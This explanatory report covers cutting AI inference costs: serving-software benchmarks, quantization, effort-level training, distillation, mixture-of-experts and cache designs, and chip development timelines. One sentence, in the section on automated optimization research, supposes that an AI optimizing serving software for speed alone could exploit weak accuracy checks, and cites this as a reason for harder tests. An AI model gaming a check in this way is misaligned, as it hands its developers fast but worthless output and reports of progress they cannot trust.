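Each step runs a long series of kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations. A kernel usually reads its input from memory and writes its result back for the next one to read. Engineers can fuse two kernels into one so the intermediate result stays on the processor. They can also have chips keep calculating while data moves between them.

vLLM cut the delay per layer by about 13 percent compared with its default version by fusing the two for Kimi K3's attention. Faster kernels speed up the whole system less when they account for little of the total time. For example, a MiniMax M3 routine that selects which cached tokens a new token should attend to became up to four times as fast in the worst case, but this raised AgentX throughput by only about 7 percent.

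### How quickly the gains arrive

InferenceX reruns its tests when the software changes, which lets readers measure progress on the same chips. The first four rows below come from Patel and colleagues and cover DeepSeek-R1. The last two come from PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* and cover the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. B200 chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, GB200 racks link 72 Blackwell chips, and GB300 racks use the improved Blackwell Ultra.

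| Hardware and software | Period | Output per chip |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chips, SGLang | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2× |
| Nvidia B200, SGLang | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2× at some speeds per user |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, TensorRT-LLM | just over a month | 1.2× at maximum throughput |
| Nvidia H200, TensorRT-LLM | October 2025 to February 2026 | no change |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, SGLang | April to June 2026 | 2.1× without speculation, 2.6× with it |
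| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra server, SGLang | from April 2026 | 2.9× with or without speculation |

The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, did not improve, because its software already ran this workload close to the chip's theoretical peak. The larger gains came on newer chips or soon after a model's release.

PyTorch's headline figure for the GB300 is a fivefold gain, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip. But the April baseline ran without speculative decoding and the June test used it, so the table gives a fairer comparison. Some of the remaining gain may come from an option to store intermediate results in 4 bits instead of 8, which changes the model's arithmetic as well as the serving software.

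Bug fixes also helped. SGLang's developers fixed one line of code that corrupted calculations on Blackwell chips, and in one run the share of accepted draft tokens rose from 0.57 to 0.70. If those shares equal the probability a in the formula, a three-token draft would yield 22 percent more tokens per pass.

Software updates can also change how rival chips compare. Until August 21, 2026, AMD's MI355X matched a B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but trailed a B200 running SGLang. Improvements to vLLM then put the B200 ahead with vLLM too. SemiAnalysis notes that the ranking changed within a week.

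These gains do not fully carry over from one model to the next. A new model design often needs new kernels and new ways of storing its cache, so the software at first runs the chip well below its limit again.

### Maxwell's result on B200 chips

On November 11, 2026, the company doubleAI published results from using its AI system, Maxwell, to optimize an entire serving program. Maxwell had previously sped up individual kernels and data-processing code. This time its task was to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia B200s with less time between sending a request and receiving the last token of the answer. The model has 552 billion weights in its main network and uses 16 billion of them for each output token, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

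doubleAI tested the result on AgentX with 1 to 1,024 agents working at once, using up to four B200s. It compared the new program with published results for vLLM and SGLang on the same type of chip:

- Peak throughput per chip was three times vLLM's, and nearly twice that of any published B200 run.
- With 128 agents, each agent got its answers about twice as fast as with vLLM, and the chips still produced more tokens in total.
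- With 1, 8 and 16 agents, answers came 28 to 32 percent faster than with the best published setup at each load.
- With up to 128 agents, nine out of ten requests received their first token within about 0.2 seconds.

The program also beat every published GB300 result on up to four chips, although the GB300 is newer and more powerful. That comparison leaves out larger GB300 setups, where the rack's fast links are most useful.

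Part of the threefold gain in peak throughput comes from handling more agents in larger batches. Maxwell's program ran 1,024 agents and produced nearly 5,000 tokens a second per chip. Published vLLM and SGLang runs stop at 128 and 256 agents, and doubleAI reports that vLLM crashes at 512 or more. If its developers fixed the crashes, vLLM might also reach larger batches.

The baselines were also at an early stage, since DeepSeek had released the model only two months earlier. The SGLang results above show how much public software can improve in that time. A comparison with DeepInfer, DeepSeek's own software for this model, which also runs on B200s, would be a harder test.

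AgentX measures speed but cannot measure whether the answers are as good as before, because it replaces the original text with synthetic tokens. doubleAI also has a commercial interest in the result because it is selling Maxwell's abilities. Still, the workload is public, and the gain over vLLM is large enough that only a very different baseline would erase it.

### How much room is left

Serving software recovers capacity that a chip already has, so its gains end when throughput reaches the chip's limit. For a given model, workload and speed per user, the most that better software can add is:

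largest remaining gain = 1 ÷ share of the chip's limit already in use

A server running at half the limit can at most double its output, and one running at 90 percent can gain at most 11 percent more. doubleAI estimated the limit for its own workload from the B200's bandwidth and arithmetic rate and the time agents spend waiting for their tools. Maxwell's program reached that limit at 64 agents and stayed within about 10 percent of it up to 256 agents. Better software can therefore add little more output on this workload unless the model changes.

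The same result gives a rough upper limit on how much of the chips' capacity public software was using. If Maxwell's program produced three times vLLM's peak, vLLM was using at most a third, and the best published B200 run at most slightly more than half.

A chip can show high "GPU utilization" and still produce less than it could, because the figure usually counts the time the chip is running any kernel, however inefficient. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* reports tests on eight workstation cards in which SGLang kept utilization at 88 to 97 percent and produced 653 tokens a second, while vLLM with speculative decoding produced 947 on the same cards.

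Default settings also account for part of the gap. Finn's *Throughputmaxxing* cites an experiment in which vLLM ran 4.05 times as fast as a plain PyTorch program with its default settings, and up to 11.53 times as fast with settings found by a simple automated search. The best settings were therefore nearly three times as fast as the defaults and required no new code.

Large AI companies have much less to gain because they already have most of these savings. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all separate prefill from decode and spread experts across many chips. If such a company reaches 70 to 90 percent of its chips' limit, better software could raise its output by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. The 70 to 90 percent range is an estimate based on the 75 percent of rated bandwidth that Erdil assumes and on how close the H200 and Maxwell results came to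 their limits. A smaller provider that runs a new model on public software could probably double or triple its output.

The gains from different methods also overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. For instance, larger batches use up the idle computing capacity that speculative decoding relies on.

Some capacity goes unused because demand varies over the day. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours as at other times, which suggests that its chips are less busy off-peak. A company could run its own research agents during those hours, though that would not make its software more efficient.

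### Why the work suits automated research

An AI system can quickly test a change to serving software on chips that are already installed. A valid AgentX run needs only 15 minutes of measurement, though SemiAnalysis measures each setup for an hour in its own runs. The score is a number, such as tokens per second per chip at a given speed. Public benchmarks also provide baselines and the exact scripts used to produce them.

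*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) counts more than 70 code changes that engineers have already contributed to open serving projects using the benchmark as a guide.

Evidence on how well AI does this work is mixed. In the experiment that Finn cites, 15 setups of leading AI agents reached up to 8.08 times the speed of the plain PyTorch program. They often matched or beat vLLM's defaults but lost to the simple search over settings when given the same amount of time. Maxwell's result is much stronger, since it beat setups that specialists had tuned for each load.

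Checking for errors slows the work of optimizing serving software. Patel and colleagues point out that a misconfigured server can run very fast while giving worthless answers. In early 2026, InferenceX checked accuracy with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems so easy that it may miss small losses in quality. An AI that optimizes for speed alone could exploit such gaps, so its developers need harder tests, which take longer to run.

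Other faults appear only when operators combine optimizations. SGLang had a memory bug when speculative decoding was used with prefill and decode running on separate groups of chips. AMD's optimizations worked well individually but poorly together, and Patel and colleagues estimated that AMD was more than six months behind on combining them in open-source software.

Testing also takes chips away from paying customers. Testing a small optimization may need only one server, but a test of DeepSeek's production layout would occupy at least 128 chips. The full InferenceX suite runs on more than 1,000 chips. In early 2026, vLLM's maintainers had no AMD MI355X chips available for automatic testing, which slowed their support for AMD hardware.

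Adopting another company's improvement takes further work. DeepSeek has published much of DeepInfer, but not the code that manages caches and balances load between servers, because that code depends on its internal systems. The published part runs only one model and does not support Nvidia chips older than Blackwell. A company with a different model or older chips would have to adapt the code and test it again before using it for live traffic.

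## Making the model itself cheaper to run

Once a server runs close to its chips' limit, it can produce more only if each task takes less work. Developers can reduce that work by storing the model's numbers in fewer bits, training the model to write fewer tokens, or building a model that does less computation for each token. Engineers can convert a finished model to a smaller number format in days. Teaching it to write fewer tokens takes post-training, a further round of training that usually lasts weeks. A new internal design requires a full training run.

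### Fewer bits per number

Developers have traditionally stored weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantizing them to 8 bits halves the bytes a chip has to read, and quantizing to 4 bits nearly halves them again. DeepSeek already trains its models in an 8-bit format, which suggests that quantizing to 8 bits reduces accuracy only slightly.

The second step is harder because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Engineers divide the weights into small blocks and give each block a scale factor that stretches those 16 values to fit the block's range. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, 16 weights share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.5 bits on average. The simplest conversion rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Better methods, such as GPTQ, round the weights so that each layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.

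Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested several conversion methods on reasoning models, without retraining them. These are their results for GPTQ on two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3:

| Model | Bits per weight | Average on six reasoning tests | Average on three general tests | Extra reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | 63.7 | |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 71.6 | 60.7 | 12% |
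| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 67.1 | 61.0 | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 74.8 | 73.0 | |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 19% |

Each test had at most 100 questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Other methods caused larger losses. At 3 bits, a method called AWQ cut the small model's reasoning average to 45.7 but its general average only to 60.3, so someone who checked only the general tests would have missed most of the damage.

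The last column affects cost directly, because a quantized model that writes more tokens loses part of what it gains on each one:

net speed-up = speed-up per token ÷ (1 + share of extra tokens)

If 4-bit weights make a model generate each token 1.3 times as fast but it writes 12 percent more tokens, the net speed-up is 1.16 times. In one of Lian and colleagues' tests there was no speed-up, as Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds at 4 bits.

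Small models also lose more accuracy when engineers quantize the intermediate results as well as the weights. *M2XFP* (2026) reports that MXFP4, a 4-bit format that many kinds of chip support, lowered average accuracy by 5.38 percent on models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 12.12 percent on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion. Better software can recover much of this loss. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that two simple corrections shrank MXFP4's accuracy gap to NVFP4 from 10 percent to under 1 percent.

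Developers with more time can use quantization-aware training, which rounds the model's numbers during training so that the model adjusts to the rounding. *QUASAR* (2026) reports that a 4-bit Qwen3-8B averaged 67.1 with the standard method and 67.6 with an improved one, compared with 68.6 at 16 bits. DeepSeek applied quantization-aware training to most of the weights in its V4 models during post-training.

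Storing weights in fewer bits saves less time when the chip also has a lot of other data to read. In the worked example with 64 users, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights would shorten a step only from 9.0 to 7.9 milliseconds, because most of the data read is KV cache. A single user would get tokens 1.7 times as fast. Nvidia's B200 can also do 4-bit arithmetic at about four times its 16-bit rate, according to *ReSET* (2026), but older chips get only the memory saving.

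### Fewer tokens per answer

A reasoning model learns to write long chains of steps because longer chains earn more correct answers in training. Developers can counter this by subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. The method in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts an effort level b, from 1 to 100, in the model's instructions and makes the penalty depend on it:

penalty = k(b) × reasoning tokens ÷ reference length, up to a fixed cap

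k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty rate at b_min, the lowest effort level used in training, and τ sets how quickly the rate falls as effort rises. Training compares each answer only with others at the same effort level, so the model learns to be brief at low effort and thorough at high effort. Users can choose any level in between.

Raising the effort from 25 to 100 uses roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. It lifts the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent, and the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 66.0 to 74.2. Most of the gain comes early, and DeepSeek found that levels from 60 to 80 keep most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens.

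Whether low effort saves money depends on the cost of a failure. In the DeepSWE figures, maximum effort uses about 2.2 times as many tokens per solved task. Low effort is the better choice if a quick automatic test can catch the failures. But a wrong step in a long research project could waste far more computation than the shorter answer saved.

Shorter answers also keep the KV cache small, so decode time falls proportionally more than the number of tokens. This saving needs no new hardware, and once a model has learned the effort levels, a developer can switch between them immediately.

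### Distillation and longer training

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger or more specialized one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which provide more information per example than ordinary training, where the model sees only the token that came next in the text.

In the version DeepSeek uses, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teachers supply their probabilities at each position. The student then adjusts its weights to reduce:

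loss = sum over teachers of (weight of the teacher × KL divergence between student and teacher)

The KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Because the student trains on text it generates, it learns to recover from the mistakes it tends to make. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training one student from more than ten teachers, each specialized in a field such as mathematics or coding. V4.1-Flash had more than 40 teachers.

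*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or when many students will share it, up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, training the student directly is a better use of the compute. A company with an expensive human-level AI researcher would already have a teacher. In on-policy distillation, that teacher only has to process the student's output, which costs as little per token as prefill.

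A distilled model can match a much larger one on the work its developers targeted. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model of 250 billion weights that combines twelve specialists. It scores 86.8 on Ko-GDPval, a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for the previous Solar model. That essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times as large. But Korean office work was the developers' main target, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

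Developers can also make a small model better by training it for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a fixed training budget gives the best result at roughly 20 tokens per weight, a rule known as the "Chinchilla" scaling law. A developer that expects heavy use can train a smaller model well past that ratio, because the smaller model costs less to run on every request. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, more than 100 for each of its 284 billion weights.

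### Using a small part of a large model

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights sit in groups called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. V4.1-Flash has 384 experts in each layer and uses six per token, plus one that every token shares. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* counts as an 18-fold cut in computation. Newer models use a smaller share of their weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of 1,600 billion, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of 2,800 billion, according to the configuration in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

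The 18-fold figure overstates the saving. It compares V3 with a dense model of 671 billion weights, but a smaller dense model could probably match V3. It also counts operations, while the cost of decode usually depends on bytes read. If routing were random, a batch of 64 tokens would use nearly two thirds of the experts in each layer of V4.1-Flash, and a batch of 300 would use 99 percent. The chips would then have to read almost the whole model at each step, as they would for a dense one.

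The batch therefore has to be much larger before arithmetic becomes the limit:

critical batch for a mixture of experts = critical batch for a dense model × total weights ÷ weights used per token

On H100s with 8-bit weights, a dense model must serve about 295 requests at once before arithmetic, rather than reading weights from memory, limits its speed. V4.1-Flash, which uses 16 billion of its 552 billion weights per output token, needs about 10,000. Large providers can gather that much traffic across many chips, but a company with a few servers gets less of the saving from using fewer weights per token.

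Comparing two generations of one model family gives a fairer estimate. V4-Flash uses 13 billion weights per token, against 37 billion for V3.2, and has less than half as many weights in total. In DeepSeek's own tests, run before post-training, it scored 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, against 65.5 for V3.2. It did worse on some coding and mathematics tests, scoring 56.8 on BigCodeBench against V3.2's 63.9. DeepSeek attributes the gains to better data and training methods as well as the design.

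### Shrinking and skipping the cache

In the worked example, the KV cache set a floor of $0.45 per million output tokens. Several attention designs lower that floor:

- Grouped-query attention is the sharing of keys and values that the model in the worked example already uses, with groups of eight heads.
- Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one short compressed list per token and lets all the heads share it.
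- Sparse attention reads only part of the cache. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step reads only the highest-scoring ones.
- Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, which the model updates at every token. Kimi K3 uses it in 69 of its 93 layers and keeps a full cache in the other 24.

V4.1-Flash combines shared heads and sparse attention with two further steps. It merges neighboring tokens into one entry, and lets most layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer. DeepSeek gives the resulting cache as 890 bytes per token, a figure that follows from the model's published settings:

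- Only four of its 40 layers write long-range cache entries. Three of them write one entry for every two tokens and the fourth writes one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token.
- Each entry holds 512 numbers of 4 bits, or 256 bytes, and 32 bytes of scale factors.
- The indexer's key for that entry holds 128 numbers of 4 bits, or 64 bytes, and 4 bytes of scale factors.

2.5 × (256 + 32 + 64 + 4) = 890 bytes

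The model in the worked example stores 327,680 bytes per token, about 370 times as much. Each request to V4.1-Flash also needs a few megabytes for its most recent 128 tokens, however long the context is.

With such a cache, the example's 64 users would need less than half a gigabyte of memory instead of 172 gigabytes. A step would take 2.6 milliseconds instead of 9.0, and a million output tokens would cost $0.18 instead of $0.63. The operator could then enlarge the batch to about 295 before arithmetic became the limit, cutting the cost to roughly $0.04. Like the earlier figures, these are best-case, but they show why cache design matters so much for agents with long contexts. DeepSeek estimates that extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises V4.1-Flash's computation per output token by only a quarter.

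The design also almost halves the computation for prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt. The second half of the layers takes its long-range entries from the output of the first half, so nearly all of the prompt can skip the second half.

It is hard to say how much accuracy these designs lose. DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit cache. V4.1-Flash scores better overall than V4-Flash with a quarter of the cache per token, but it is also larger and had more training. On LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, against 51.5 for the much larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek warns that the indexer may pick the wrong tokens in situations the company has not tested. Such an error could be hard to notice, because the model would answer as if the skipped passage did not exist.

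### How long each change takes

The measured results fall into three groups by lead time:

| Lead time | Change | Saving | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Convert Qwen3 models from 16-bit to 4-bit weights | about 70 to 75% fewer weight bytes | under 1 point on reasoning tests, 4 to 12% more tokens |
| Weeks | Quantization-aware training of Qwen3-8B | about 70% fewer weight bytes | 1.0 to 1.5 points |
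| Weeks | Train effort levels, then use 25 instead of 100 | about 60% fewer output tokens | 8 to 9 points |
| A full training run | V4.1-Flash instead of V4-Pro | 67% fewer weights used per output token | 13 points on factual recall, little or none on many other tests |

Some changes to attention belong in the middle group. DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.1, a finished model, by continuing its training, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists this as the only change to the architecture. A deeper redesign leaves little to reuse. When Solar's developers moved to a new architecture, the weights they could reuse from the old model made up only about 2.3 percent of the new one's.

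A developer with enough chips can finish the final training run quickly. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, compared with two for inference. V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion training tokens therefore required about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as much arithmetic as running the model on 135 trillion tokens. If 10,000 H100s sustained 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, they would finish in about 13 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $6 million.

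This estimate leaves out post-training, failed runs and the experiments that led to the design. Experiments can take far more compute than the final run. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or training released models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). An automated research workforce would also need chips for experiments, and it would have to take them from the chips it runs on.

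DeepSeek's releases suggest that the whole cycle takes roughly five months at least. Engineers were already tuning public software for V4 in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash followed in September with a new attention design and a third as many active weights as V4-Pro. The cycle may have taken longer, because DeepSeek may have begun work on V4.1-Flash before V4 came out.

A developer cannot count on getting all of these savings again. The first model able to do human-level research will probably already be a mixture of experts with a compressed cache and low-precision weights, so its developer would have to find further improvements.

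### Facts a small model cannot hold

Models have needed fewer and fewer weights to reach the same level of reasoning skill. In 2024, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues proposed the "Densing Law", under which capability per weight doubles about every 3.5 months, so that a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on some benchmarks.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that this does not apply to facts. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact such as the year a particular museum opened. Estimates from earlier experiments put the capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so 16 billion weights would hold 4 to 8 gigabytes of facts, and 552 billion would hold 138 to 276 gigabytes.

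Li tested this with 1,400 questions, from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Across 93 open models, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, newer ones did not score measurably higher than older ones. The Densing Law would predict a gain of 0.0129 a month, but Li measured 0.0013, too small to distinguish from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, total size predicted scores better than the number of weights used per token. This helps explain the design's success, since it cuts the computation per token without removing the weights that hold the facts.

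DeepSeek's models show the same pattern before post-training:

| Model | Total weights | SimpleQA Verified (facts) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 30.1 | 90.8 |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 42.3 | 93.0 |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 billion | 55.2 | 92.6 |

A smaller model mostly loses rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested models on scholarly references, found that larger models improve mainly on less-cited work. That could matter for an AI doing research, which often needs obscure results.

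Engineers can move some of this knowledge out of the expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI can look facts up, but this takes extra tokens and time, and it has to recognize when a lookup is needed. V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion weights in lookup tables called Engram. The last few tokens determine which rows the model needs, so the server can keep the tables in ordinary memory instead of HBM and fetch those rows in advance.

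### Matching a benchmark and matching a model

A small model can match a large one on a test where both score near the maximum and still be worse at harder work. DeepSeek compared V4.1-Flash with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5 on three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
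| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 30.0 | 11.8 | 43.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 12.4 | 51.8 |

The three models look almost equal on version 2.1, but Opus 5 succeeds far more often on version 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that similar benchmark scores do not mean its model equals the leading closed systems on the hardest problems.

The V4-Pro column is more encouraging for cheap models. V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro, its much larger predecessor, by a wide margin on the hard versions, so a developer can sometimes cut a model's cost and improve its ability at the same time. DeepSeek also tested its models before post-training on how well they predicted text from its internal documents and code, which were not in any public benchmark. V4.1-Flash did better than V4-Pro there too.

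Other evidence suggests that small models are catching up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect the gap between cheap and expensive models to close, because each increase in training compute improves models less than the last. In their analysis, cutting inference costs tenfold lets a user run a model ten times as large, equivalent to one with a hundred times the training compute. But they caution that scores on nearly solved benchmarks can converge simply because no model can score above the maximum.

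Small differences also grow over long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues model a task of p steps, all of which must succeed, as:

success on the task = (success on one step)ᵖ

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 50-step task 61 percent of the time, while one that gets 97 percent right completes it only 22 percent of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the gap may be smaller. Still, a developer that wants to replace its research model with a cheaper one would need to test the new model on long research tasks, which take more time and chips than a benchmark of short questions.

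## Designing a new chip and getting it into a data center

A new chip can cut costs further than software can on an installed chip, but it takes much longer to arrive. OpenAI spent nine months designing its first chip, Jalapeño, and will probably need about 11 months more to manufacture, test and install it. AI could shorten the design work far more than the steps that follow it.

### From architecture to installation

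Engineers begin with the architecture, deciding how to divide the chip's area between arithmetic and memory, which number formats to support and how many HBM stacks to attach. They test these choices by simulating the models they expect customers to run when the chip is ready. If they guess wrong about those models, part of the chip goes to waste.

They then describe every circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, which specifies what each part does on each tick of the chip's clock. Software translates this code into logic gates.

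Verification means looking for errors in the code before anyone builds the chip. Engineers run selected and random tests on a simulated chip, and prove some circuits correct mathematically. They cannot test every input. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

In physical layout, software places the gates and memory blocks and connects them with many layers of metal wiring. Engineers repeat this until signals arrive on time and no part of the chip draws too much power. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

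A mask maker turns the design into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. The factory uses them to build transistors and wires on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies, mounts them next to stacks of HBM and tests the result.

The first working chips go back to the engineers, who look for remaining errors and get the software running. The factory then makes chips in volume, another company assembles them into racks, and the data center's staff connect the racks to power, cooling and networks.

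| Step | Kind of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Thinking and computation | Part of design, 9 to 18 months in all |
| Hardware code | Thinking | Part of design |
| Verification | Computation and thinking | Part of design |
| Physical layout | Computation and thinking | Part of design |
| Masks | Physical process | About 3 weeks (assumed) |
| Wafer processing | Physical process | 12 to 20 weeks |
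| Packaging and testing | Physical process | Up to 6 weeks |
| Debugging, volume production, racks and installation | Mostly physical process | About 6 months |
| Total | | About 20 to 31 months |

The table gives one figure for design because the four steps overlap, and companies seldom publish a separate time for each. The nine-month figure is OpenAI's. *This is how AI should be used* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time, which implies about 18 months for other companies. IAPS's guide to chipmaking gives a year or longer.

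The wafer and packaging times are 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, as reported in an article on EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. They may be too short for AI chips, since mounting HBM is harder than ordinary packaging. The six months in the last row come from Jalapeño's schedule.

### Why a wafer takes months

A factory builds a chip one layer at a time, so the processing time depends mainly on the number of layers:

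processing time ≈ mask layers × days per layer

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, uses 81 masks in its 5-nanometer process, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. Robert Leachman of UC Berkeley estimated in 2017 that factories take 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, and the best ones 0.8. At the average rate, 81 layers take 81 to 122 days. SemiAnalysis' 2021 article *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* gives a figure of about three months, which is within this range.

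Chips can take longer to make on newer processes. TSMC planned to start mass production on its 3-nanometer process in the second half of 2022 but did not expect revenue from it until early 2023, because the first wafers would take so long to finish.

For each layer, machines clean the wafer, deposit material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, project the mask's pattern onto the film, etch the exposed parts and inspect the result. An advanced wafer can go through 1,400 steps, and it spends most of its time waiting for the next machine, as EmbeddedRelated explains. The machines are so expensive that factories keep them busy nearly all the time, which creates queues. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue:

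average time at a machine = processing time ÷ (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

In a simple queueing model, a wafer spends twice its processing time at a machine that is busy half the time, and ten times its processing time at one that is busy 90 percent of the time. Real factories schedule wafers more evenly, so their queues are shorter, but they would still make fewer chips if they left machines idle more often to finish each wafer sooner. A factory can also move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue, which helps a company test a prototype but cannot work for a full production run.

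### Errors found after manufacture

Engineers can fix an error in hardware code with an edit, but once the error is in silicon, they have to change the design, order new masks for the affected layers and process new wafers. With three weeks for masks, 13 for wafers and six for packaging and testing, a full second pass takes 22 weeks, or about five months.

The delay is shorter if the fix affects only the metal wiring. The factory builds the transistors first and the wires above them, so it can hold some wafers back after the transistor layers and finish them later with corrected wiring. Pericom, a maker of simpler chips, reported in 2013 that it could finish such wafers in as little as five weeks. Engineers can sometimes use software to avoid the faulty circuit, though this usually makes the chip slower.

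Even the largest designers make such errors. Nvidia told investors in August 2024 that it had changed a mask for its Blackwell chip so that more chips on each wafer would work. It had already sent samples to customers, and large-scale production began only late that year.

### Jalapeño and Rubin

OpenAI developed Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom and the server hardware maker Celestica, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres*. OpenAI announced on June 24, 2026 that going "from design to production" took nine months. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Built an Nvidia-Beating Inference Chip in Nine Months* gives the period more specifically as initial design to tape-out, so it excludes manufacturing and may also exclude earlier research into what kind of chip to build.

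OpenAI had early test results in June, so it had working chips by then. If masks, wafers and packaging took five months, tape-out was in about January 2026 and design began in about April 2025. OpenAI planned to install the chip by the end of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *We Made A Chip And It Is Fast*. That makes about 20 months from the start of design to installation. If the factory rushed the prototypes, the total could be a month or two shorter.

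In OpenAI's tests on three open models, Jalapeño did up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Some of the software updates described earlier doubled or tripled the output of installed chips within a few months.

Nvidia announced Rubin in June 2024, told investors in August 2025 that the chips were in the factory, and launched Rubin in January 2026. It published measured results on August 24, 2026, in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), 26 months after the announcement and a year after it said the chips were in the factory. Design had probably begun before the announcement, so the full development time was longer.

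Koparkar reports that a rack of Rubin chips produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 rack, in a test that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only about 2.4 times the GB300's, so the 30-fold gain probably applies at speeds where a GB300 rack can serve very few users at once. The gain for slow, cheap output is likely to be much smaller.

### How Nvidia releases a chip every year

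Peake lists Blackwell for 2024, Blackwell Ultra for 2025, Rubin for 2026 and Rubin Ultra for 2027. Nvidia can release a chip every year although each takes more than two years to develop, because it works on several at once:

chips in development = development time ÷ time between releases

Nvidia takes 26 months to develop a chip and releases one every 12 months, so it has two or three in progress at any time. One may be in the factory while engineers verify the next and others plan the one after that.

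Some releases also reuse most of an earlier design. Blackwell Ultra, for example, was a mid-cycle update with more memory and about 1.5 times Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic speed.

Even with yearly releases, a new idea can therefore take more than a year to reach customers. Rubin's chips were in the factory about eight months before engineers began tuning public software for DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. If that model's attention design had needed a new kind of circuit, Nvidia would have had to start again to add it to Rubin.

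### What AI tools have shortened

OpenAI's nine-month timeline is the clearest public sign that AI can speed up chip design. The company says its own models sped up the work, and Roach reports that other chip companies have asked how it did this.

The result does not show how much of the saving came from AI. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, and OpenAI had Broadcom's experience to draw on. A chip made only for language-model inference also needs fewer features than a general-purpose GPU, so there is less hardware code to write and verify. The figure covers all the design steps together, so it does not show whether AI helped most with hardware code, verification or layout.

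AI is well suited to writing hardware code, since a simulator can test each version automatically. Verification is harder to speed up safely. If the same AI writes a circuit and its tests, it may misunderstand the specification in the same way both times, and the faulty circuit will pass the tests. Mathematical proofs avoid some of these errors, but only if engineers have stated the required behavior correctly.

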